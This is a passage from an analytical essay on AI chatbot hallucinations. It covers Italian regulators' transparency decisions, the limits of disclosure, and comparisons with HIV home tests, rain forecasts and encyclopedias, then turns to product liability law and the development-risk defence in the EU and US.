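The authority later closed cases against the French company Mistral and the operator of the chatbot service NOVA AI on similar terms, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* calls the commitments a concrete benchmark for adequate transparency.

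If so, the benchmark is low, because none of the notices described in the DeepSeek decision includes an error rate. AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, sets out the argument that users need information about hallucinations to choose between NOVA AI and its competitors, even when the service is free. Users would need comparable error rates to make that choice, because a warning that every chatbot displays cannot help them choose between chatbots.

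### Whether disclosure is enough

Many people will ignore whatever a company discloses. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Few people will probably read DeepSeek's translated terms either. A permanent banner is easier to see, but it is the same whether the user wants a poem or a drug dose, so people have little reason to keep reading it. A notice that appeared only for subjects with high measured error rates would be more informative.

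Disclosure can still protect people who never read it. A hospital's purchasing department can reject a product because of its test results, and a journalist can discover that a published rate has changed. These readers need the details that a banner leaves out.

The complaint that disclosure shifts work from the company to its users is harder to answer. Telling users to "always verify" is much less reasonable when the developer could prevent an error with less effort than users would need to catch it. The consistency check removed most of GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA, and telling users about those errors would not justify leaving them in. Disclosure also does little for a patient whose doctor relies on a false summary, since the patient never sees the warning and did not choose the product.

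Developers can also choose flattering tests. OpenAI's post about Astra carried the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so users on other settings may get worse results. Repeating a test and publishing the best result lowers the published error rate only a little. If a model's true error rate is 4%, the lowest result from five separate tests of 1,000 questions will be about 3.3% on average. Choosing the test and the denominator can make far more difference, as the figures for GPT-5 suggest. Outside testers reduce this problem if they choose the questions and keep some private. Forlini also quotes Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, as wanting companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

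DeepSeek's notices could provide some evidence about what general warnings achieve, though not about the effect of publishing an error rate. The new notices appear for people who write in Italian, so researchers with access to usage data could compare how often those users checked sources before and after the change. Users writing in a language whose notice stayed the same would serve as a comparison group.

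To test whether disclosing error rates is enough, a company could randomly show users no notice, a general warning or the measured error rate for the subject of their question, and record how often they acted on false answers. Disclosure would be enough for a given use if the share of answers that were both false and acted on fell below the limit for that use, such as the one in 10,000 calculated earlier for drug doses. The trial should include a fourth group whose assistant declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong. If that group learned as many truths as the others and acted on fewer falsehoods, publishing the error rate would not excuse the company from making the same change for everyone.

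## How diagnostic tests, weather forecasts and reference works came to be relied on

A company that publishes its assistant's error rate is doing what weather forecasters and makers of medical tests have done for decades. People rely on forecasts, medical tests and encyclopedias even though they know that all of them are sometimes wrong. That may be a reason to rely on language models too, depending on what the older sources provide besides an error rate.

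### What a positive test result means

Two figures describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no medical test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Patients usually want to know something else, which is how likely their own result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on prevalence, which is the share of the people taking the test who have the condition:

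positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Suppose 10,000 people take a test that is 99% sensitive and 99% specific, and 1% of them have the condition. Of the 100 people who have it, 99 test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't, 1% test positive, which is another 99 people. So a positive result is right only 50% of the time. If 0.1% of the 10,000 have the condition, about 10 positives are correct and 100 are false, so a positive result is right about 9% of the time.

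The same arithmetic applies to a program that checks a language model's answers. Suppose the program flags 90% of false answers and 10% of true ones. If 5% of the model's answers are false, about 32% of the flagged answers are false. If the developer improves the model until only 1% of its answers are false, that share drops to about 8%, and users will have more reason to ignore the flags.

### A home HIV test that misses one infection in twelve

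In July 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test, the first over-the-counter kit that let people test themselves for HIV at home. The user swabs their gums, puts the swab in a vial and reads the result 20 to 40 minutes later. FDA's *Information regarding the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test* gives a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of 99.98%. The test therefore misses about one infection in 12 and gives a false positive to about one uninfected person in 5,000.

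Professionals using the same kind of test detected about 99% of infections, according to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. The lower figure for home use came from studies of untrained consumers (FDA, *First Home-Use HIV Kit Approved for Self-Testing*, 2012). The trial result was 92.98%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.64% to 96.92%, so the kit might have been missing more than one infection in eight (*First rapid, over-the-counter home HIV test given OK*). POZ reports that the lower limit worried the FDA staff who presented the data, and that an analysis of the trial predicted about 3,800 false negatives a year. The FDA's advisory committee still voted 17–0 to recommend the kit (Gaffney, *US Regulators Approve First Over-the-counter HIV Test Kit*, 2012).

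The next table uses the FDA's figures to calculate what a result would mean for groups with different rates of infection.

| Prevalence among users | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | about 1 in 12,500 |
| 1% | 98% | about 1 in 1,240 |
| 10% | 99.8% | about 1 in 110 |

A negative result is least trustworthy for the people at highest risk, who have the most reason to take the test.

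The FDA approved the kit because it gave people another way to get tested. The agency said in its announcement that about one in five infected Americans did not know they had HIV, and that many new infections came from these people. Suppose that 1,000 infected people use the kit and it detects 920 of the infections. Without the kit, some of them would have gone to a clinic, where a test would have detected 99% of infections. The kit therefore finds more infections unless more than about 93% of these people would have gone to a clinic. This calculation leaves out the harm of false reassurance, since someone with a false negative result may put off treatment or infect a partner.

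The kit also came with help for people who received a wrong result. The FDA tells users to confirm a positive result in a medical setting, and warns that a negative result is unreliable if they may have been exposed to the virus in the previous three months. The box contains two booklets about HIV and the results, and a 24-hour telephone line offers advice and referrals. This help is much more useful than a general notice that the kit can be wrong, because it tells people what to do after each result.

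### How probabilities entered the weather forecast

US government forecasters began experimenting with rain probabilities in the 1950s (Wilks, *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*) and made them part of the national forecast in 1965. Ruth and Huntemann (2017), of the National Weather Service, quote a June 1965 proposal by George Cressman of the Weather Bureau. He wanted to make forecasts more useful by telling the public how uncertain they were. He assumed that forecasters could predict these probabilities reliably and that the public could understand them after "some brief indoctrination".

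The second assumption was optimistic. A 30% chance of rain officially means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inches will fall at a given place during the forecast period. Some people take it to mean the chance of rain anywhere in the area, which is usually higher. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes a survey of almost 700 forecasters in which even many of them used definitions other than the official one. Forecasters and the public resisted the new forecasts at first, but Murphy and Winkler thought that by the early 1970s the forecasts had become an important part of the service.

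Forecasters also needed a way to mark a probability. If it rains after a forecast of 70%, the forecast was neither simply right nor simply wrong. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²,

where n is the number of forecasts, fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gives to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Many later researchers count only one of the two outcomes for rain, which halves every score.

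Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and so a 30% chance of no rain. If it rains, the score for that day is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)², or 0.18. If it stays dry, the score is 0.7² + 0.7², or 0.98. Brier scored ten real forecasts, for a period in which it rained three times, and got 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts distinguished wet periods from dry ones fairly well.

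Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.42. If she claims to be certain of rain, she scores 0 when it rains and 2 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.60, which is worse. Most tests of language models create the opposite incentive, because they give credit for a correct guess and none for admitting doubt.

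### How well forecasters are calibrated

Wilks says the official forecasts have been so well calibrated over many years that people can take them at face value. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) report less favourable results in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, which compares 12.8 million rain forecasts from three providers with two years of measurements at 734 US weather stations. The National Weather Service's probabilities were on average 2 to 6 percentage points too low, depending on the season and how far ahead the forecast was. For the warmer half of the year, most failed the researchers' calibration test.

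The test was strict, however. A set of 10,000 forecasts of a 30% chance of rain would fail if it rained on 32% of those occasions. Some of the bias may come from how the Weather Service displayed its forecasts. It usually did not show a 10% probability, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero.

A forecast can be slightly miscalibrated and still be very useful. The Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts for the colder half of the year reduced the Brier score by 47% compared with always quoting the average frequency of rain, and its three-day forecasts for the warmer half reduced it by 22%.

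Commercial forecasts were sometimes much worse. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found that when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The company's near-term forecasts of 40% to 90% were well calibrated. In the later study by Bickel and colleagues, its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were less accurate than quoting the average. Yet its website had more than 41 million visitors a month. People may rely heavily on a source without knowing which of its statements are reliable.

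Weather forecasts have the advantage that anyone can compare them with the weather. Outside researchers could find faults in the forecasts because these were public and the government kept rainfall records, although the researchers also asked the providers how the forecasts worked.

### A storm that nobody forecast

In November 1980 two lobster boats, the *Fairwind* and the *Sea Fever*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the government forecast good weather. By the time the forecast changed, they had reached the fishing grounds at Georges Bank and could not turn back. Winds exceeded 70 knots and the waves were 30 to 40 feet high. The *Fairwind* sank, killing three men, and a wave swept another man off the *Sea Fever*.

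A government buoy at Georges Bank had been sending erratic wind readings since September, so the national weather centre had stopped passing them on to forecasters. The trial judge found the government negligent for not repairing or replacing the buoy, and found that accurate readings would have let forecasters predict the storm in time. He awarded $1.2 million to the families of three of the men, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Must Pay Damages for 3 Killed in Storm* (1985).

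The First Circuit appeals court reversed this judgment in *Brown v. United States* (1986). A federal statute protects the US government from lawsuits over discretionary functions, which include decisions about how much to spend on a service. The families argued that the government had encouraged fishermen to rely on its forecasts and so had to prepare them with due care. The court replied that accepting this argument would make the government liable for nearly every service, because people rely on all of them. It also worried that an agency facing heavy damages for an imperfect service might decide not to provide it.

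The judges contrasted this with a 1955 Supreme Court case about a lighthouse. The government had no duty to build the lighthouse, but after listing it in an official guide, it had to take care that the light worked, because a sailor who sees no light will assume there is no danger. The judges called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". They also held that the government did not have to tell mariners that the buoy was not working, since it had not claimed that it was.

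*Brown* offers little protection to a company with a fallible assistant, because the immunity belongs to the government and courts have applied other rules to private publishers of faulty books and charts. The contrast between a forecast and a lighthouse may be more relevant. Everyone knows that tomorrow's weather is uncertain, but an assistant that gives a lift's capacity is stating a present fact, and a building manager has less reason to expect it to be wrong. The comparison with the lighthouse is only partial, because the government ran the lighthouse and the company does not run the lift.

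### Wikipedia and Britannica

In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published a comparison of science articles in Encyclopaedia Britannica and Wikipedia, which volunteers write. Experts reviewed 42 pairs of articles and found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, counting omissions and misleading statements as well as factual errors. The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) gives the averages as 3.9 and 2.9 per article. The reviewers also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, according to Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005).

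Many people took *Nature*'s comparison as a vindication of Wikipedia, although it found about a third more errors in Wikipedia than in Britannica. Newswatch's *Britannica bites back in Wikipedia row* (2006) reports that Britannica published a 20-page rebuttal in March 2006 criticising *Nature*'s methods. Britannica complained that some reviewers had received excerpts of articles, or text from its other publications, and that *Nature* had not checked whether the errors they reported were real. *Nature* stood by its article.

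The first complaint is serious, since a reviewer who sees only an excerpt may report that something is missing when the full article includes it. Counting errors per article also puts long articles at a disadvantage, because they have more room for mistakes. And the results cover only science, where Wikipedia may have been stronger than on other subjects. But they do show that a respected, professionally edited encyclopedia, which people had trusted for more than two centuries, contained many errors.

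People came to rely on Britannica partly because it has named editors who decide what to publish and can correct it. Mistakes in print had to wait for a new edition, but everyone who owned the same edition could see the same text. Wikipedia's readers can correct or introduce a mistake within minutes. UC San Diego's *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate* quotes a notice that new users could not edit Wikipedia's article about itself because of vandalism. In 2004, Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of Britannica, criticized Wikipedia as a "faith-based encyclopedia" because nothing guarantees that open editing will improve an article.

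Wikipedia, which has no editor in chief to vouch for its contents, relies on footnotes that let readers check its claims and on a public record of every change to a page.

### Five conditions, and whether language models meet them

These examples suggest five conditions that make it more reasonable to rely on a fallible source.

| Condition | OraQuick | Official US rain forecasts | Encyclopedias |
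|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | A trial with untrained users | Comparison of many forecasts with recorded rain | Occasional reviews by experts |
| Stated use | Detecting HIV, with a second test to confirm | The chance of rain at a place in a fixed period | General reference |
| Feedback | The result of the second test | The weather, within days | Complaints and edits from readers |
| Correction | A new result from the clinic | A new forecast | Edits or a new edition |
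| Accountable body | The manufacturer and the FDA | The National Weather Service, though it is hard to sue | Britannica's editors, but nobody comparable at Wikipedia |

The list of conditions is an interpretation of three cases, and parts of it fit them only loosely. The conditions are better understood as reasons to think that people's trust is roughly warranted. They do not explain why people came to rely on these sources, since people bought encyclopedias long before anyone counted the errors.

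Language models partly meet the first condition. Developers and outside groups measure the models' errors, but mostly on questions chosen to be difficult, so the results do not show how often a model errs in ordinary use. The OraQuick trial, by contrast, measured what happened when ordinary people used the kit.

General-purpose assistants do worst on the condition of a stated use, because their developers offer them for almost anything. A tool that only looks up lift capacities could easily meet it. The accuracy rules in the EU's AI Act will not cover most of the assistants' uses.

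Developers of language models get less complete feedback than weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether a prediction of dry weather was right. Users can report false answers, and OpenAI builds tests from such reports, but a manager who believes a wrong load limit given by a model may never discover the mistake. Developers therefore hear mainly about errors that users can notice, which are probably the less dangerous ones.

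When a company corrects an error in its AI assistant, it rarely contacts people who already received the false answer. A Wikipedia reader can return to the page and see what has changed, but a user who asks an assistant the same question again may get a different answer with no sign that the first was wrong.

As for accountability, users can identify the company that makes each major assistant, which is more than Wikipedia offers. Authorities in Italy and Texas have also taken action over misleading claims or inadequate warnings. But no US agency has to approve a chatbot's accuracy before its release, whereas the FDA had to approve OraQuick's.

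### Whether the comparison is fair

Critics of the comparison can point out that a medical test answers one question, while people can ask an assistant anything. An HIV test's sensitivity of 92% is informative because every user is asking whether they have HIV. No single figure could describe how reliable an assistant is on acronyms, tax law and load limits.

Encyclopedias, like assistants, cover thousands of subjects, and a sample of 42 articles still gave *Nature* useful results. A developer could sample real questions on each subject in the same way. This works better for common subjects than for rare ones, since a sample of 10,000 questions might include only two or three about lifts. Experts can also read an encyclopedia's fixed set of articles in advance, whereas an assistant writes a new answer each time.

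Companies also replace the models behind their assistants several times a year, so a published error rate may soon apply to a model that is no longer in use. The FDA approved a particular test kit, and the manufacturer could not quietly replace it with one that worked differently. But forecasters also change their methods, and Wikipedia changes every minute. The National Weather Service deals with this by checking its forecasts continually, and its verification page has included monthly charts of Brier scores for rain. A developer could repeat its tests after every change to a model and publish the results in the same form, so it seems companies can remove this difference.

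An assistant's false answers look like its true ones, but this is also true of diagnostic tests and reference works. A false negative on an HIV test looks exactly like a true negative, and a wrong date in Britannica looks the same as a right one. The HIV test, however, has a known error rate for each kind of result and a better test to follow it. An assistant's user often has neither, and an assistant, unlike a test strip, can make a false answer more convincing by explaining it in detail.

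A model would be more like a weather forecast if it attached a probability to each factual answer. Its developer could then grade those probabilities with a Brier score. To check answers about lift capacities, the developer would have to pay someone to read the manufacturers' plates, whereas forecasters can check their forecasts against the next day's weather.

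## Whether unavoidable error is a defence in product liability

Suppose an assistant tells a building manager that an old lift with no overload sensor carries twelve people, when its real limit is eight. She lets twelve people in, the lift drops, and a passenger breaks his leg. He sues the company behind the assistant under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. The company replies that the error was unavoidable, which could mean any of three things:

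1. Nobody could have discovered the risk when the company released the assistant.
2. Nobody could have built a safer assistant.
3. The company knew about the risk but could not remove it.

The impossibility theorems make it very hard to claim that the risk was undiscoverable. Proofs that certain kinds of model must state falsehoods have been public since 2024, and OpenAI researchers helped write some of them. The proofs lend some support to the claim that a known risk could not be removed, at least where their assumptions hold. They do little to show that nobody could have built a safer assistant, because a safer one might have declined to answer the question.

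"Ought implies can" also helps the company less here than it might expect. In much of the world product liability is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The passenger can claim that the company ought to pay for his leg, which it is able to do, without claiming that it ought to have prevented the false answer.

### What counts as undiscoverable

European product liability law dates from a 1985 directive, which member states implement through their own legislation. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The producer can still escape liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time "was not such as to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

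The leading case on the meaning of the development risks defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into a test of ordinary care. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not cite any British ruling that had read the Act that way.

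But they also explained how demanding the defence is. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any field, regardless of normal industry practice or what the producer actually knew. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find.

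The research on hallucination is in English and free online, and developers publish hallucination rates for their own models. A company could still use the defence for a kind of fault that nobody had imagined. For an ordinary false answer, it would have to describe the defect more narrowly, for example by arguing that everyone knew assistants make mistakes, but nobody could have known that this one would be wrong about this lift.

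### The infected blood case

Blood services made a very similar argument in the High Court in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions in England and Wales. The blood services had known for years that some donations carried the infection, and in the late 1980s their leading expert put the rate at about 3%. They had no direct test for the virus at first, and Britain did not begin routine screening until September 1991. The services argued that the defence should cover them because they could not have found the infection in any particular bag of blood.

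Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument. He thought the defence was meant to protect innovators from unknown risks, and the services wanted protection from a known one. Once accessible research has revealed that a defect exists, a producer who keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, and can insure against the cost. Burton applied this rule even though the services were obliged to supply hospitals. He concluded that known risks fall outside the defence "even if unavoidable in the particular product".

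A company that knows 1% of its assistant's answers are false, but not which ones, is in much the same position as the blood services. On Burton's reasoning, having no way to spot the false load limit would not by itself entitle the company to the development-risk defence.

Burton also found that the blood was defective, because patients were entitled to expect clean blood. He held that it did not matter whether anyone could have avoided the infection, how much precautions would have cost, or how much good transfusions do. Doctors knew about the risk but rarely told patients, and Burton did not accept that patients were expecting "a form of Russian roulette".

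This part of the judgment is harder to apply to an assistant. Burton called an infected bag a non-standard product because it differed from the clean bags. Every user of an assistant has the same model, which works as its developer built it even when it gives a false load limit. Burton would have judged a standard product like this partly by comparing it with similar products and asking whether the public knew about the risk and accepted it.

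The company could then argue that everybody knows chatbots make things up. Burton thought public acceptance would require publicity and probably express warnings, and that even these might not be enough. A person can also accept that an assistant will sometimes get an acronym wrong without accepting the same risk for a lift.

### Broken hips and hot coffee

Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable. In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), Mr Justice Hickinbottom rejected a man's claim over his artificial hip, whose steel stem had broken about three years after the operation. He held that safety is relative, since no effective medical product is free of risk. A car would be safer with bulletproof glass, but nobody would seriously call an ordinary car defective for lacking it. He thought the ease of removing a risk could affect how much safety people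 are entitled to expect, but could not settle the matter alone.

Hickinbottom discussed a 2002 case in which customers sued McDonald's after hot drinks scalded them. The restaurant could have removed the risk by serving the drinks cold, but people want hot coffee and know that it can burn them. An assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would likewise avoid errors but be useless, and no court is likely to require it. A developer would find it much harder to argue that the consistency check makes an assistant useless, because GPT-5 kept most of its right answers when researchers applied it.

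In *Gee v DePuy International* (2018), Mrs Justice Andrews broadly followed Hickinbottom. The claimants' artificial hips had metal surfaces that rub together and shed tiny particles, which cause a harmful reaction in a small minority of patients. She held that a known risk of normal use is not in itself a defect. Every artificial hip wears out if the patient lives long enough, so treating wear as a defect would make every hip defective. The claimants had to show that their hips carried an abnormal risk of early failure compared with others on the market, and they did not.

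Andrews agreed with Burton that a producer has no defence merely because a risk was unavoidable. She said a drug with an unpredictable side effect that causes brain damage would almost certainly be defective, even if nobody could have prevented the side effect. But she thought that what the public is entitled to expect might sometimes depend on whether the producer could have reduced the risk.

The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly about another metal hip in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics*. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2022) explains that patients were not entitled to absolute safety from a product of this kind, and that the consumer had to prove a defect. The manufacturer had withdrawn the whole range from sale, but according to Cooley's *UK Supreme Court rules on whether a product is defective*, the court did not treat this as enough to prove a defect. A developer that withdrew an unreliable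 model would presumably not be admitting that it was defective either.

On this approach, the injured passenger would have to prove that the assistant hallucinated more often than people were entitled to expect, not just that it hallucinated. He might do this by asking it and competing assistants about a few hundred lifts. General tests such as Omniscience would be weaker evidence, because most of their questions are unrelated to safety.

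The law gives little help in deciding how many errors are too many. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) criticises *Wilkes* for rejecting much of Burton's framework while giving little guidance on when a product is defective. A judge can compare a hip implant with decades of records on other implants, but general-purpose assistants have a much shorter record, and each new model changes it.

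### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, which would have left products released on that day covered by neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

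The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. It also covers a free chatbot if the company supplies it as part of its business. An assistant released before the directive applies stays under the old rules, but probably not for long, because developers replace their models several times a year and a substantial change to a product, including one made through an update, counts as a new release.

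The development-risk defence survives in a narrower form. Under the old directive, it depended on the knowledge that existed when the product went into circulation. Under the new one, it also depends on the knowledge that exists while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers never gives up control. If researchers discover a new kind of error a year after release, the company will find it hard to argue that the fault is still undiscoverable.

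Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by arguing that a fault arose after release if it came from their own software updates or their failure to supply an update needed for safety. According to the preamble to the European Union's product liability directive, a company whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" should also remain liable for the harm this causes. The preamble does not bind judges as the articles do, but it guides them, so a court is unlikely to accept unpredictability as an excuse.

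Member states can also exclude the development-risk defence. They may keep existing national rules that do so, if they notify the Commission in time, or introduce new exclusions for particular categories of product where the public interest justifies them. Luxembourg and Finland had already excluded the defence when Burton decided the blood case. In a country that excluded it for AI systems, a company would be liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody could have discovered the defect.

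Proof will often matter more than the defence, because the passenger cannot inspect the model. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the assistant was defective if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and he does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Internal test results showing a low error rate for load limits would suggest that the assistant was safe, but a high rate would suggest that the company knew it was not.

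Warnings give the company only limited protection. A court must consider how a company presents its product, but according to the preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The company also cannot exclude liability in its terms of use. The manager's failure to read the plate would not reduce what the company owes the passenger, because under the directive a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. If the manager herself had been hurt, a court could have reduced her compensation because of her own carelessness.

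The directive protects developers most by limiting the harms it covers. It compensates only people, not companies, and excludes purely financial losses.

| Result of a false answer | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A lift passenger breaks his leg | Yes, if a defect in the assistant caused the injury |
| A user follows a false instruction and destroys family photographs | Yes, on the same condition, if the loss cost the user something |
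| An office lift breaks | No, because the owner uses it only for business |
| A court fines a lawyer for citing invented cases | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An assistant calls an innocent man a murderer | No, unless he suffers medically recognised psychological harm |

Victims of the harms in the last three rows may still have claims under other national laws, such as contract, negligence or defamation law. But strict liability does not cover many of the best-known harms from hallucination.

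### Unavoidably unsafe products in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Many state courts draw on the Restatements, summaries of legal principles that the American Law Institute publishes. Comment k in the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, is the closest thing to a defence for risk that cannot be removed. It covers products that "in the present state of human knowledge, are quite incapable of being made safe". The main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injury but prevented a dreadful death. A seller of such a product avoids strict liability if it prepares the product properly and gives a proper warning.

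Courts have applied comment k mostly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. No present knowledge can make a general-purpose model answer everything correctly, which gives a developer some grounds for extending the comment to an assistant. However, a person bitten by a rabid dog had no good alternative to the vaccine, whereas the manager could have read the plate. Comment k also covers only products that cannot be made safe for their ordinary use, and a developer can make an assistant safer for questions about lifts by having it decline them.

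The third Restatement, published in 1998, covers products liability and divides defects into those of manufacture, design and warning. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however much care the maker took. The passenger might argue that the company intended its assistant to give true answers, so every false answer is a departure, like an infected bag of blood. It would then not matter whether the company could have avoided the error. The company would reply that its software ran exactly as designed. The company's description seems better because every copy of the model shares the weakness, so a court would probably treat the case as one of design.

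Under the third Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Whether anyone could have built a safer assistant is then a question of evidence. Some states do not require the claimant to show an alternative design. The "state of the art" usually means what was feasible when the seller supplied the product. It is a complete defence in some states and only evidence for the jury in others.

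### Whether a more cautious model is an alternative design

A model that abstains more often could be such an alternative if it was feasible at the time and kept most of the product's usefulness. Checking for consistency by asking a model the same question twice requires no new science, and researchers had published several ways of detecting likely hallucinations by 2024. The company might object that an assistant that declines questions is a different and inferior product, as a convertible with a steel roof would be. That objection would be strong against an assistant that declined nearly everything, but it is weaker against the consistency check, which removed about one in seven of GPT-5's right answers on SimpleQA, and weaker still against a rule that applied only to load limits.

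The passenger would also have to show that the alternative would probably have prevented his injury. The SimpleQA results give a rough idea of his chances if he knew nothing else about the error. The consistency check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

American civil courts generally decide facts by whether they are more likely than not. On these figures, the check would probably have stopped a false answer from any of the first three models but not one from Claude Opus 4.5. The passenger could get better evidence by asking the same version of the assistant about the same lift twenty times. If it gave different numbers, the check would probably have made it decline. The check would have made no difference if it answered twelve every time, and he would then need to propose another design, such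 as one that looks up the manufacturer's figure.

Unavoidable error is a much stronger defence where liability depends on fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT had given a journalist a false report that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, relying partly on the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. The judge also rejected the idea that a publisher is negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since this would amount to strict liability.

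### Whether a false answer is a defect in a product

All these arguments assume that product liability law applies to false answers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. The judges treated the book's paper and binding as a product, but not its ideas, because they feared strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

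The judges in *Winter* had to distinguish a series of cases about Jeppesen, a company that publishes charts for pilots. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), an aircraft had crashed in Alaska while its crew were using a Jeppesen chart. Jeppesen argued that the mistake was in the landing procedure the government had supplied, but the Ninth Circuit still held the company liable for a defective product. A court might also reject this argument from a developer that blames its training data. The *Winter* judges compared the charts to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

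An assistant is like the encyclopedia when it explains the history of lifts, but more like the chart when it gives the manager a number that she uses directly. A tool that only supplied load limits would be even closer to the chart.

The European Court of Justice faced a similar question in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain with grated horseradish and leave it on for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical copy that contained it.

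The new directive keeps this distinction. Under its preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the contents of files such as e-books. Developers will argue that an assistant's answer is information. The passenger can reply that he is complaining about the software, which produced a dangerous answer when it could have declined. The preamble also treats the traffic data in a navigation system as a component of that system, so supplying information can be part of how a product works. His argument seems stronger for software whose main function is to answer questions, but a court could easily disagree.

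American courts have begun to make a similar distinction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned ideas or expressions within the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the distinction was never tested before a jury. The case was about a harmful attachment to a chatbot, and someone injured by a chatbot's false statement would have more trouble separating the app's design from its words.

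Legislation could settle the matter. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court.

### A duty of accuracy about people

If an AI assistant falsely calls a man a murderer, he may have a remedy in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. It also gives people the right to have false data about them corrected.

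In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not filter it out without also blocking other information about him. The theorems on arbitrary facts do not imply that a finished assistant must guess a birthday it has never learned.

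In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint after ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It mixed this with true details, including his home town and the number of his children. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story. But noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model, and asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

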